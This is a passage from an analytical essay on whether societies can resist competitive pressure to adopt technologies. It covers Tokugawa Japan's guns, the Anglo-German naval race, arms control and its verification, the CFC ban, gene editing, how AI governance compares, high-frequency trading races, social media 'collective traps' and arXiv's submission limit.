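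*Giving Up the Gun?* (Enomoto, 2018) collects historians' evidence, much of it from local surveys, that there were many guns in Japan. In parts of the Kumamoto domain, villagers had 1,630 firearms in 1634 and 2,173 in 1641. In the Matsumoto domain in 1687, villagers had more than 1,000, while the warriors had only 200. On Shiiba mountain, 955 households had 436 guns in 1745, and the number had risen to 586 by 1836. After a major uprising in 1637–38, one lord confiscated 324 firearms from the surviving rebels, but his successor gave them back.

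The "sword hunt" of 1588, before Tokugawa rule, required villagers to hand over firearms, but in practice officials cared more about who carried swords in public, because swords marked a man as a warrior. Villagers kept guns to shoot boar and deer and registered them with the domain. A village could refuse a gun to someone it thought selfish. According to Enomoto, lords and villagers also had an informal understanding that neither would shoot at the other. When villagers took guns to a protest, they fired them as signals.

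Japanese gun-making declined in the late seventeenth century. Gunsmiths in Sakai, one of the main centres, made about 2,500 guns a year in the 1660s and no more than about 500 by 1700. Flintlocks had reached Japan by 1643 but never replaced the older matchlocks. Scholars disagree about the reason. Alexander Astroth, quoted in lupusyonderboy's blog post *Putting the genie back in the barrel (part 4)* (2021), argues that the shogunate deliberately ended manufacturing and innovation. Others think people had little use for better guns once the civil wars were over.

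If peace was the reason, Japan was hardly a holdout, because its rulers gave up nothing they needed. If Astroth is right, they were withholding a useful weapon, but mainly from their own lords. Either way, the Tokugawa could let military technology stagnate because they had already beaten their rivals at home and no foreign power was pressing them. This explanation supports Dafoe's theory better than the story about forgotten guns, because it accounts for both why the competitive pressure stopped and why it returned.

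### Perry and the Meiji reforms

The American commodore Matthew Perry arrived in Japan in July 1853 with four warships, two of them steamers, and demanded that the country open its ports. In Dafoe's account, the Japanese asked whether he would bring his ships when he returned, and he said he would bring more. He came back in early 1854 with a larger squadron and, without fighting, got a treaty that opened two ports.

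Japanese officials had seen the danger coming. In 1842, watching Britain defeat China in the Opium War led the shogunate to withdraw a standing order to fire on foreign ships. But it did not rebuild its forces on a scale that could have stopped Perry.

Perry's visit restarted competition inside Japan. British ships bombarded Kagoshima, the capital of the Satsuma domain, in 1863, and a fleet from four Western countries attacked the Chōshū domain's batteries at Shimonoseki in 1864. Both domains then bought Western rifles and ships. Chōshū defeated a larger shogunate force in 1866, and in 1868 the two domains, not a foreign army, led the overthrow of the shogunate. Howell (2023) argues in *Technology, Military Reform, and Warfare in the Tokugawa-Meiji Transition* that new technology and military reorganisation helped speed up the collapse and were not simply responses to it.

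The new Meiji government abolished the domains in 1871, introduced conscription in 1873 and banned most people from wearing swords in public in 1876. It also sent senior leaders to the United States and Europe to study how those countries worked. In 1905 Japan won a war against Russia. Some reforms, such as adopting the Western calendar in 1873, had little to do with firepower. Japan's leaders also wanted Western governments to regard the country as civilised, partly so that those governments would renegotiate unequal treaties.

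Force, or the threat of it, ended Japan's seclusion after just over two centuries. It did not determine who would govern afterwards, and the Meiji leaders modelled much of their programme on countries they both admired and feared.

### Britain's local power stations

Dafoe's example from British electricity needs more correction, because Britain built a national grid before the Second World War. Drawing on Thomas Hughes, Dafoe says that Britain kept its local power systems, which suited its ideas about democracy, until the war, when their cost became excessive. Parliament legislated for the grid in 1926. Engineers had built most of it by 1933, at first as a set of regional networks, and were running it as a single system by 1938.

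Hughes was right that Britain had been slow. Before the First World War, Greater London had about 65 electricity suppliers and 70 power stations, using ten frequencies. In Chicago, one company already provided most of the supply. British law let local councils run their own supply or eventually buy out the private firms, and both councils and firms resisted plans that would have made them depend on someone else's power stations. One such plan, for large stations to supply London, failed in Parliament in 1905. But a company around Newcastle had connected its stations and was selling cheap power to shipyards and factories, so British culture did not rule out a larger system.

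The problem became more obvious during the First World War, when munitions factories needed more electricity and neighbouring suppliers often could not share it. A 1919 law encouraged suppliers to combine but did not require it, and few did. By 1925 a government committee was warning that Britain used much less electricity per person than other industrial countries. The 1926 Act set up a public board to connect the most efficient power stations and sell their output to local suppliers.

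In this case, the holdout gave way about twenty years after the London plan failed, mainly because of cost, though the war and foreign examples added to the pressure. Market competition alone could not have forced the change, because local suppliers had legal monopolies that kept cheaper producers from taking their customers. A Conservative government had to override them. Hundreds of councils and companies still kept part of what they had been defending, and sold electricity to homes and businesses until nationalisation in 1948, which had as much to do with the Labour government's beliefs as with engineering.

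### The Anglo-German naval race

Britain launched HMS *Dreadnought* in 1906. With ten heavy guns and steam turbines, it outclassed every earlier battleship, including those in Britain's own large fleet. The Admiralty went ahead partly because American and Japanese designers were already working on similar ships. Germany had to widen the Kiel Canal and enlarge its docks to use ships of that size, but it still began building its first dreadnought in 1907.

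Britain's new Liberal government tried restraint. The Admiralty had planned to order four large warships a year, but the government ordered three in 1906, three in 1907 and two in 1908. It hoped that the Hague peace conference of 1907 would limit armaments, but the conference set no limits. In 1908 Germany passed a law to start four large ships a year until 1911. British newspapers and the Conservative opposition demanded eight new ships. The government ordered all eight in 1909, and Australia and New Zealand paid for two more.

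This is the clearest case here of a rival's decisions defeating an attempt at restraint, and the attempt failed in only about three years. But ministers were responding partly to a threat that did not exist. The Admiralty feared that Germany was secretly building faster than its law allowed. Winston Churchill, who had opposed ordering all eight ships, later wrote that there had been no secret German dreadnoughts. Better information might have led to a smaller order, though Germany's public programme would still have worried the Admiralty.

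By August 1914 Britain had 29 of the new battleships and battlecruisers in service and Germany had 17, on one common count. The race had already slowed. Germany started two large ships in 1912 and three in 1913, down from an earlier rate of four a year. Its leaders were more worried about France and Russia by then, and the army bills of 1912 and 1913 added well over 100,000 soldiers. The German central government also found it hard to raise taxes, while Britain could use its income tax to pay for more ships. In 1912 Churchill, by then in charge of the navy, announced that Britain would keep a 60% lead in dreadnoughts and build two ships for every one that Germany added to its existing plans. The next year Alfred von Tirpitz, who ran the German programme, indicated that he could accept roughly that ratio.

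The two governments never signed an agreement. Talks in 1912 failed because Germany wanted Britain to promise neutrality in a European war, and Germany later rejected Churchill's proposal for a year without new ships. Germany slowed its shipbuilding because it could not win at sea and wanted the money for its army, so the slowdown owed more to competition on land than to restraint. Still, the case shows that a country can fall behind in an expensive technology for years without being conquered, as long as it has other ways to defend itself.

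Germany did not have to start the naval race, either. It was a land power, and no rival was about to invade it by sea. Some historians think its leaders wanted a fleet mainly to challenge Britain's position in the world, while others stress its use in rallying middle-class voters behind the monarchy. The competitive pressure that seemed irresistible to British ministers in 1909 therefore resulted at least partly from a choice by Germany's leaders.

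### Missing holdouts and mutual causes

Historians know most about holdouts that survived long enough to change their minds, so counting only Japan and cases like it would make refusal look safer than it was. The Moriori of the Chatham Islands, east of New Zealand, had a law against killing in war. When about 900 Māori arrived with guns in 1835, the Moriori met and decided to keep the law. The invaders killed or enslaved them, and their population fell from about 1,700 to around 100 by the 1860s. The Moriori had refused war rather than guns, but other societies that made unusual choices about weapons probably met a similar end and left even less evidence.

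The records can also mislead in the other direction, because dramatic reversals attract historians, while a community that does without a machine for centuries may never appear in a book about technology. Dafoe says he looked for a case in which a society had resisted competitive pressure, and that few are as clear as Japan's, because people absorb outside pressure gradually and imitate societies they admire. There is no complete list of refusals from which to calculate how often they fail.

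Rivalry and technology also cause each other. *Dreadnought* intensified rivalry by wiping out much of Britain's lead in older ships, which gave Germany a better chance of catching up. Treating competition as a fixed outside force on technology is therefore misleading. A statistical test showing that one leads the other by a few years cannot separate their effects on each other over a century.

A delay as long as Japan's is also a form of control, though its value depends on what a society needs the time for. Sweden's parliament put off railways for more than 25 years, and London's suppliers put off large power stations for about 20. The shortest delay was in Britain, where the Liberals held back on battleships for three years while a nearby rival was openly building them.

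## Historical evidence that dangerous technologies can be held back

Most of the holdouts that gave way to rivals had acted alone. People have also worked together to hold back dangerous technologies, through treaties, laws and professional rules. Some of these attempts have lasted for decades. Others failed almost at once, and in one case outsiders could not prove the failure for years.

### Nuclear weapons

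American and British scientists began work on an atomic bomb because they feared that Germany would build one first. According to Wellerstein's *When did the Allies know there wasn't a German bomb?* (2015), that fear peaked among American scientists in mid-1942, when the physicist Arthur Compton warned, without any intelligence about German work, that German bombs could fall in 1943. At about the same time, the Germans decided that a bomb would take more effort than they could spare. By the end of 1943 British intelligence had concluded that the German programme was making no real progress, but General Leslie Groves, head of the Manhattan Project, the American bomb programme, would not rely on this while any doubt remained. In November 1944 the scientist leading a search of captured German laboratories reported that Germany had no bomb and was unlikely to get one soon.

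Only one scientist, the Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat, then left the project's laboratory at Los Alamos. In *Rotblat Account*, he recalls asking colleagues who had also joined because of Germany why they stayed. Most often they said they wanted to see whether their calculations were right. Some expected the bomb to save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and others feared for their careers. He thought most scientists at the laboratory had no moral scruples and were content to let others decide how to use their work. He also remembered Groves saying in March 1944 that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets.

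Fear of a German bomb started the Manhattan Project, but its leaders continued after Germany was no longer a rival. Competition can't fully explain this, since nobody else was close to having a bomb. The United States was still at war with Japan, however, and Groves at least was already thinking about the Soviet Union as the next rival.

The world's stock of nuclear warheads fell from about 70,300 in 1986 to about 12,187 at the start of 2026, according to the regularly updated *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025). The decline is limited evidence of restraint, because most of the cuts came in the 1990s, when the Cold War had ended and the two largest nuclear powers had less reason to compete. The total is still falling only because the United States and Russia are dismantling warheads they had already retired. About 9,745 warheads are available to armed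 forces, roughly 130 more than a year earlier (Kristensen and Korda, 2026, *World nuclear forces*). New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired in February 2026. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute expects the total to start rising again (*Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks*, 2026).

The small number of nuclear states is more impressive. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb in the 1970s, but only nine have it today. *Paths Untaken* (2022), by Matthijs Maas, counts between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states began or considered, and most ended without a bomb. Sweden gave up a serious programme in the 1960s. South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons promise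 not to acquire them and let inspectors into their civilian nuclear plants.

Many of these countries had help in refusing nuclear weapons. West Germany and Japan relied on American protection, and the United States put heavy pressure on South Korea and Taiwan to stop their weapons programs. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and now has about 60 warheads.

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 limited the United States and the Soviet Union to two defensive sites each, with up to 100 interceptors per site, and a 1974 protocol cut this to one site each. The idea was that if neither side could shield itself from retaliation, neither would be tempted to strike first or need extra missiles to get through the other's shield. Each side monitored the other by satellite, as the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation explains. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018)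 argues that the treaty's supporters managed to serve disarmament, stability and national advantage at once, so they did not all have to want the same thing.

The preamble to the ABM Treaty said that limiting missile defences would be a "substantial factor in curbing the race" in offensive weapons (quoted in the Arms Control Association's *The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty at a Glance*). Yet the world's stock of nuclear warheads grew for 14 years after the treaty was signed. The United States shut its only missile defence site in 1976, while the Soviet Union kept one around Moscow. The United States withdrew from the treaty in 2002, saying it had to build missile defences for its territory, forces and allies. SIPRI reports that the planned US Golden Dome missile defence system could cost $1.2 trillion.

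### Biological weapons

President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in November 1969, although tests over the Pacific had suggested that aircraft could spread germs across very large areas. The United States already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. Germs also act slowly and can drift back over the attacker's own troops, and some advisers worried that American research would show poorer countries how to make a cheap weapon of mass destruction. The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975, bans countries from developing, making or stockpiling such weapons, but it has no inspectors.

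The Soviet Union helped sponsor the Biological Weapons Convention and broke it from the start. In the early 1970s its government set up Biopreparat, an organisation that looked like a civilian drug developer and worked on weapons using anthrax, plague and smallpox. At its height the whole Soviet programme employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Officials blamed infected meat, and some Western scientists believed them. The American government was suspicious but learned the programme's scale only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted to the programme in 1992.

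Some Soviet scientists later said they had assumed the Americans were cheating too. Without inspections, neither side could prove that it had stopped. Governments spent much of the 1990s negotiating a system of inspections, but in 2001 the United States rejected the draft. American officials argued that inspectors would miss determined cheats while exposing companies' secrets and research on defences against germs.

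### Chemicals that destroy the ozone layer

Manufacturers used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam because they were cheap, stable and hardly toxic. In 1974 two chemists warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which blocks harmful ultraviolet light. Producers disputed this for years. In 1985 British scientists reported a severe seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. Two years later governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which at first required rich countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. Later amendments required those countries to phase out CFCs completely by 1996. Poorer countries had longer to comply, and a fund paid their extra costs.

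When the Montreal Protocol set limits on chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in 1987, many of their uses had no good substitutes. DuPont, the largest producer, had cut back its research on substitutes around 1980, when new regulation seemed unlikely, and resumed it once limits seemed likely. Electronics firms found that they could clean many circuit boards with water or other solvents. The treaty helped create substitutes by guaranteeing a market to whoever invented them. Some of the first replacements turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, and in 2016 countries agreed to reduce them.

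The protocol also made it costly to stay out. Members had to stop importing CFCs from non-members, and later rules restricted CFC exports to non-members and trade with them in products containing CFCs. Suppose a country would save $3 million by continuing to use CFCs and earns $10 million by exporting refrigerators that contain them. Once members make up more than 30% of its export market, staying out would lose it more than it saves. Each new member gave the remaining countries more reason to join, and every country eventually did.

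The United States might have acted anyway. Its Environmental Protection Agency estimated that avoiding skin cancers would be worth far more than giving up CFCs would cost, even if no other country gave them up. For the United States, this was like the two-firm game when a disaster harms each firm so much that it is Careful whatever its rival does.

In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising since about 2012. Other researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China, where factories had used the chemical to make foam. The Chinese authorities cracked down, and emissions soon fell. Air samples taken hundreds of kilometres away had been enough to detect the cheating without entering a factory.

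### Cloning and editing human beings

In 1997, scientists announced the birth of Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell. She was the only lamb to result from 277 attempts, so trying the same method on people would have been reckless. Dozens of countries banned human reproductive cloning, though the United States never passed a federal ban. Chinese researchers cloned monkeys by a similar method two decades after Dolly, but nobody has credibly reported the birth of a cloned person.

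Heritable gene editing changes an embryo's DNA in a way that the resulting person can pass on to their children. In 2015 the organisers of an international summit declared that it would be irresponsible to start a pregnancy this way before scientists had settled the safety questions and society had reached broad agreement. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui nevertheless announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to make them resistant to HIV. Their father had the virus, but doctors could already prevent infection by washing the sperm, so the editing exposed the girls to an unknown risk for very little benefit.

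Several foreign scientists had known of his plans, and some urged him to stop, but none warned the public. A journalist uncovered the experiment in a Chinese register of clinical trials. China had guidelines against the experiment but no specific criminal penalty. A court jailed him for three years for practising medicine illegally, and China has since made it a crime to implant edited or cloned embryos. Professional norms had held for three years before one determined scientist broke them, and the rules then became stricter. American start-ups have since raised money for research on editing embryos, which will test those rules again.

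### When restraint works

| Technology | Advantage given up | Who had to hold back | How others could detect cheating | Substitute | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New nuclear arsenals | Very large | Dozens of capable states | Inspections, satellites, spies | An ally's protection, for some | Since 1968, with exceptions |
| Missile defence | Small at the time | Two states | Satellites | Threat of retaliation | 30 years |
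| Biological weapons | Disputed | A few large programmes, later many laboratories | Mostly leaks and defectors | Nuclear weapons, for some | Since 1975, but the Soviet Union never complied |
| CFCs | Large at first, then small | A few big producers, eventually all countries | Air samples, trade records | New chemicals and methods | Since 1989, with some cheating |
| Human cloning | Small | Any capable laboratory | Colleagues, journalists, genetic tests | Other fertility treatment | Since 1997 |
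| Heritable gene editing | Small so far | Any capable laboratory | Colleagues, trial registers | Embryo screening, for most couples | 3 years before the first breach |

The bans on germ weapons and CFCs differed most in how easily others could detect cheating. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that detection is also the main obstacle to limiting arms. A state can always let inspectors go everywhere to prove it isn't cheating, but those inspectors may also learn how to defeat it in a war.

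Their model has one state that could arm and another that monitors it. A deal saves both of them the cost of an arms race or a war, and the monitoring state can offer part of that saving as a reward, R, which the first state loses if it is caught cheating. Leaving out the discount for later payoffs, the first state keeps the deal if

[λ + τ(1 − λ)]R ≥ λG − k

Here λ is the chance that an attempt to arm succeeds in a given period, G is the gain from success, and k is the cost of the attempt. The other side notices an unfinished attempt with probability τ and always notices a successful one.

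In an invented example, an attempt to arm costs 1 and has a 10% chance of bringing a gain of 50, so cheating is worth 4 on average. The deal saves the two states 10 in total. If satellites would catch 20% of unfinished attempts, a state that cheats can expect to lose at most 2.8, so no deal will hold. If inspectors would catch 50%, the expected loss can be as high as 5.5, and a deal is possible as long as the state that could arm gets at least 7.3 of the saving. That leaves the monitoring state at most 2.7. If its inspectors learn military secrets that would be worth more than that to it in a war, it will do better to break the deal, and again no agreement can last.

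Coe and Vaynman tested the idea on three arms races that account for almost 40% of the world's military build-up in the past two centuries. Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, above all at Saddam Hussein's palaces and the offices of his security service. He had good reason to hide where he slept and who guarded him, because the United States was trying to overthrow him and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of guilt. Both sides would have been better off with a deal than with the 2003 war.

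In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union banned intermediate-range missiles and agreed on inspections that limited what each side could learn about the other's permitted weapons. The Americans had first proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", but then realised that they did not want Soviet inspectors in their own factories. The two sides settled on narrower inspections, which included a sensor at a factory exit that could recognise a banned missile without revealing the design of a permitted one.

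*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) examines which technologies make this problem worst, based on how easily outsiders can tell military from civilian uses and how widely armies and businesses use the technology. Military and civilian uses of nuclear plants are hard to tell apart, because the same equipment can make reactor fuel or material for bombs. But the plants are separate from most other military and industrial activity, so inspectors learn little else of value. Warships are the reverse, since navies use them for many purposes but spies can tell a battleship from a cargo ship without going aboard. States have made agreements about both nuclear plants and warships.

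Arms control is hardest when a technology's military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart and it is in use almost everywhere, a combination Vaynman and Volpe call the "dead zone". Of the 24 military technologies they studied, they put cyber weapons, drones, motor vehicles, modern biotechnology and, from about 1970, space technology there. The only agreement on any of these is the Biological Weapons Convention. The United States and the Soviet Union tried three times between 1978 and 1989 to ban anti-satellite weapons. The Soviets wanted the ban to cover the Space Shuttle, since a spacecraft that can repair a satellite can also sabotage one, and the Americans could not find a way to prove that the Shuttle was harmless.

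The two papers share an author but differ on why talks on freezing missile numbers failed in 1964 while similar talks succeeded in 1972. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites. Vaynman and Volpe instead point out that by 1972 the Soviets kept military missiles in underground silos and launched civilian rockets from well-known sites, so the Americans could tell them apart. Both changes happened within a few years of each other, so we can't tell from this case alone which mattered more. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) argues that small satellites and AI can help states verify an agreement, but that an adversary can use the same information to gain a military advantage.

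Maas lists many technologies that governments or companies delayed or dropped for reasons other than formal agreements, including nuclear-powered aircraft, radiological "death dust" and Edward Teller's plan for a bomb about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. He thinks people underestimate how common restraint is, because a weapon nobody built leaves little trace. He has collected about 160 candidate cases but says, rightly, that many need more investigation. His published list includes a 250-year Japanese ban on firearms, which the evidence on Tokugawa gun ownership contradicts. He also attributes the failure of electric cars in the early twentieth century to buyers thinking petrol cars more masculine, although batteries at the time also gave electric cars a short range.

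### Whether people gave up anything useful

Perhaps people hold back only what they don't much want. The United States closed even the one site that the missile defence treaty allowed it to keep, and it left the treaty when it wanted missile defences more. It gave up germ weapons when it had something more reliable, while the Soviet leaders, who evidently valued germ weapons more, kept theirs. Few people want a clone of themselves, and most couples at risk of passing on a genetic disease can have their embryos screened instead.

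CFCs were very useful, so the objection has to rest on what a country loses by switching to the next best option. For CFCs, that loss shrank as substitutes arrived. It is also smaller for an ally that can rely on American nuclear protection instead of its own weapons. People can therefore sometimes make restraint easier by deliberately developing a substitute.

Nuclear weapons fit the objection less well. Sweden had no formal ally to protect it when it gave up its nuclear weapons programme, and some of the states that gave up theirs had dangerous neighbours. American pressure explains some of these decisions, but in those cases the bomb was still useful and the pressure outweighed its usefulness. Battleships are another counterexample, because the leading navies agreed at Washington in 1922 to limit them while they were still the main measure of sea power. Coe and Vaynman find that this treaty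 and its successor held back competition in large warships until the mid-1930s, though the same countries went on competing in other arms. Before the First World War, Britain had tried to build fewer battleships without an agreement, and the attempt lasted about three years.

The objection can also become circular because, as Maas warns, once a state has abandoned a technology, people tend to assume that it would never have worked. A fair test needs evidence from before the decision, such as how much governments were spending and what their tests had found. On that evidence, biological weapons seemed more promising in 1969 than they do in hindsight. Still, no country in these cases gave up a technology for decades, without a substitute or an ally, while its main rival openly used it to get ahead.

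### How AI compares

The most advanced AI has some of the features that helped in these cases. Only a few companies, in even fewer countries, can build it, so an agreement would not need many members at first. Training it takes large data centres and specialised chips, and few firms can make the best chips. Governments that controlled the supply could refuse to sell chips to non-members, much as members of the Montreal Protocol refused to trade CFCs with non-members. But this would work only while outsiders could not make good enough chips themselves, and a limit based on large data centres would miss a developer who learned to train such AI in smaller ones.

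Good substitutes for AI are harder to find. A hospital or an army that gives up a more capable system has nothing else that does the job as well. For some uses, a narrower or better-tested system might come close, and research that made such systems more useful would make restraint easier, as the new refrigerants did.

AI also earns money at every stage of its development. Maas finds that technologies were easier to abandon when they needed long and uncertain effort before they were useful, when they belonged to a single institution, or when the public disliked them. He thinks these conditions are weaker or missing for AI. He still wants people to study restraint as a backup, but says in *The history, epistemology and strategy of technological restraint* that he is not yet convinced restraint is the right strategy.

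Experts are most pessimistic about verification. Vaynman and Volpe expect attempts to control military AI to face "insurmountable challenges", because military and civilian systems look alike and an inspector who could tell them apart would also learn many other secrets. Their evidence doesn't support so strong a claim, because their study excluded technologies that are only components of weapons or only make them work better, and they describe AI as an enabling technology. A treaty might also limit something easier to observe than software, such as the number of chips in a data centre, though inspectors would still have to check what the chips were doing without copying the models on them. Vaynman and Volpe instead suggest rules about behaviour, such as what a state may do with AI in a crisis, but others could respond only after somebody had broken a rule.

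The prize may also be larger with AI. Some Cold War agreements rested on both sides accepting that neither could win, but a race for a lasting monopoly on AI may offer no such basis, according to War on the Rocks, an online defence magazine. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* points out that rivals also have to want a deal before verification matters. They need not be friends, since the Americans and Soviets signed several agreements while aiming thousands of warheads at each other.

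AI developers would give up less under pacing than under a ban, because they would lose months rather than the technology. The naval treaties are the closest precedent, since they limited an arms race without abolishing the weapon. But battleships took years to build, in shipyards that spies could watch, so other navies had time to respond to cheating. A company that secretly trained a better model could put thousands of copies to work within days, leaving rivals much less time to respond.

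## Measured competition in trading, social media and scientific publishing

Historians can show that a navy or a parliament gave way to competition, but they can rarely measure the harm that competition did. Economists have estimated that harm for high-frequency trading and for two social media apps. The research archive arXiv has published figures on the extra work it faces now that AI makes papers easier to write. In all three cases, people fully control their own tools. A trading firm's software follows its orders, a student can delete an app in seconds, and a chatbot drafts the paper its user asked for.

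### Racing to trade on an old price

E-mini futures, the contracts at the centre of the flash crash, trade in Chicago, while a popular fund that tracks the same share index trades near New York. Their prices should move together, so when the E-mini's price jumps, any offer to sell the fund at its old price is briefly a bargain. The firm that posted the offer tries to cancel it, and other firms try to accept it first. The exchange processes messages one at a time in order of arrival, so a firm that is a microsecond (a millionth of a second) ahead can take the whole offer. Economists call this latency arbitrage.

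Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, studied this pair of securities from 2005 to 2011. They found about 800 such opportunities a day, worth roughly $75 million a year. As firms became faster, the duration of the typical opportunity fell from 97 milliseconds in 2005 to 7 in 2011, but the profit from each one hardly changed because it depended on being faster than the other firms. *The Need for (Trading) Speed* (Romero, 2015) mentions one of their investments, a $300 million private project in 2010 for a cable between New York and Chicago. The cable cut about three milliseconds from the round trip, but microwave links were soon faster.

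In a simplified version of their model, ordinary investors pay for the race between trading firms. Ten equally fast firms trade a share, and one of them posts the prices at which it will buy and sell. A hundred times a day, news makes one of those prices out of date, and the other nine firms race to accept it before the posting firm cancels it. The winner gains £50 at the posting firm's expense. The posting firm cancels in time in one race out of ten, so it loses £4,500 a day, while each of the other nine makes £500. Any firm can choose either role, so both must be equally profitable. To cover its losses and match the others' £500, the posting firm has to earn £5,000 a day from ordinary investors through its spread, the gap between its buying and selling prices.

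If ten trading firms share £5,000 a day equally and each spends £400 of its share on fast equipment, each keeps £100. If only one firm gave up the equipment, it would lose every race and earn nothing. If all ten gave it up, each would still win its share of the races and keep £500, but then any one firm could buy the equipment back and win everything. This is a prisoner's dilemma, as *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) also observes. In the full model, new firms keep joining until the industry spends the whole £5,000 on speed.

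If the firms agreed to stay slow, investors would still pay £5,000 a day. Their cost comes from the rule that whoever arrives first gets everything, and equally slow firms would still race under that rule.

### What the races cost

Ordinary market data show only completed trades and standing offers, so researchers can see who won a race but not who lost it. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, used every message that firms sent to the London Stock Exchange over nine weeks, including failed attempts to trade or cancel. They found about one race a minute for each of the hundred largest companies. Races most often lasted 5 to 10 microseconds, and they made up about 20% of trading volume. Six firms accounted for more than 80% of the wins and losses.

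The average race was worth only about half of the smallest amount by which the share's price can move. Together, the races cost investors about half a basis point, or 50p on a £10,000 trade. *How Much Screening Buys a Second?* (2026) puts this at a third of the effective spread, a standard measure of what investors pay to trade immediately. Aquilina and his co-authors estimated that eliminating these races would reduce the cost of trading by 17%, and that races in the world's stock markets are worth about $5 billion a year. The worldwide figure is the least certain because it extrapolates from one exchange to markets with different rules and mixes of traders.

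*Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* reports that early studies found algorithmic trading narrowed spreads. Firms that compete on speed also compete to offer good prices, so the findings above do not show that investors were better off before computers. The 17% is the saving from changing how the exchange handles computers' orders while keeping the computers.

### Trading in batches

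Budish and his co-authors proposed that exchanges collect orders over a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, and then match them all at a single price. *Libra* (2019) gives a formula for how this would shrink a speed advantage. If each batch lasts L and one firm is d slower than its rival, news that sets off a race comes early enough for both to reach the same batch with probability (L − d)/L. If the exchange then chooses between them at random, the slower firm wins with probability

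½ × (L − d)/L

A firm that is one millisecond behind never wins under continuous trading, but it wins 25% of the time with two-millisecond batches and 33% with three-millisecond batches. With batches of a tenth of a second, a firm that is 10 microseconds behind wins 49.995% of the time, so it would have almost no reason to pay to close the gap. These percentages understate the change, because firms in the same batch can also outbid each other. If several know that a share is now worth more, they bid its price up and the bargain mostly disappears. Budish and colleagues told the CFTC, the US futures regulator, that batches would probably also make small flash crashes less likely.

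By 2024, no major exchange had adopted the idea, according to *Minimalist Market Design* (2024), though some had tried related ones. The American exchange IEX delays incoming orders by 350 microseconds so it can update certain prices before fast traders reach them, and it has stayed small. Taiwan's stock exchange used to match orders in batches every few seconds but switched to continuous trading in 2020.

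Exchanges have little reason to end the race for speed because they profit from it. a16z crypto's *High-frequency trading and the design of financial markets*, which introduces a talk by Budish, explains that modern exchanges make their money from data and speed rather than trading fees. They charge for fast price feeds and for space to put a computer next to their own. Moving to batch auctions would make both less valuable. Even if the change attracted investors, rival exchanges could copy it, and the first exchange would have given up its speed revenue for a brief lead. A regulator could require every exchange in a country to change at once, but none has done so.

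### Apps that many users would rather nobody had

A trading firm that falls behind loses money, but someone who leaves a social network loses touch with people, which is harder to value in money. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025) estimated that value in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, a study of more than 1,000 American college students. They first asked how much each student would need to be paid to deactivate a TikTok or Instagram account for four weeks while everyone else kept using theirs. Then they asked whether the student would like all participants at the same university, including the student, to deactivate. Students who wanted this could offer to pay for it, and those who didn't could say how much they would need to be paid to accept it.

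The average figures below come from the 2023 version of the paper, in which Bursztyn and colleagues also estimated how many active users would be better off if the platform did not exist.

| | Payment needed to leave alone | Amount students would pay for everyone to leave | Active users who would be better off without the platform |
|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | $59 | $28 | 64% |
| Instagram | $47 | $10 | 48% |

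The usual way to value a free product is to ask people how much they would need to be paid to give it up. By that measure, TikTok is worth $59 a month to the average student. That figure combines how much students enjoy the app with how much they would dislike being the only one without it. A second question, about a month when nobody has TikTok, separates the two. Compared with that month, the average student values a month when everybody has it at −$28 and a month as the only one without it at −$87. For Instagram, the figures are −$10 and −$57. Students keep their accounts because leaving alone is the worst of the three options.

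The $59 and $47 figures are more reliable because the researchers paid some students to deactivate, so exaggerating could make a student miss a payment worth taking. The question about everyone leaving also had incentives, but one student's answer was unlikely to decide whether a whole campus deactivated. People have less reason to think hard about a choice that will probably never take effect, and offering $28 to be rid of TikTok may partly express disapproval. The students were also valuing a four-week break, which might appeal to people who would not want the app to disappear for good. The experiment is therefore better evidence that many users feel trapped than of exactly how much they would pay to get out.

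The case is weaker for Instagram. Slightly fewer than half of its active users would be better off without it, and the average value users place on it is negative only because those users feel more strongly than the rest. A campus vote to abolish Instagram could therefore fail even if students would, on average, pay to get rid of it. College students may also be influenced more than older people by what everyone around them uses.

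Closing one platform would not necessarily help, either. India banned TikTok in June 2020, and within weeks Instagram had launched its own short-video feature there. A rule that covers several platforms is more likely to work. Since December 2025, Australian law has required the largest platforms, including TikTok and Instagram, to keep children under 16 from having accounts. A 14-year-old without an account is much less isolated if her classmates don't have one either, though this depends on how many of them get round the law.

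### Two papers a month

Researchers use arXiv to share papers before peer review. Volunteer moderators check that each submission looks like genuine research in the right field. On 1 October 2026 arXiv limited everyone to two submissions a calendar month, with no more than three under consideration at once. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, announced the limit as a "stopgap" while arXiv improves its tools and works out what to expect of authors who use AI. She explained that before AI, people could only write papers so fast, and moderators only had to restrain the few who far exceeded that pace.

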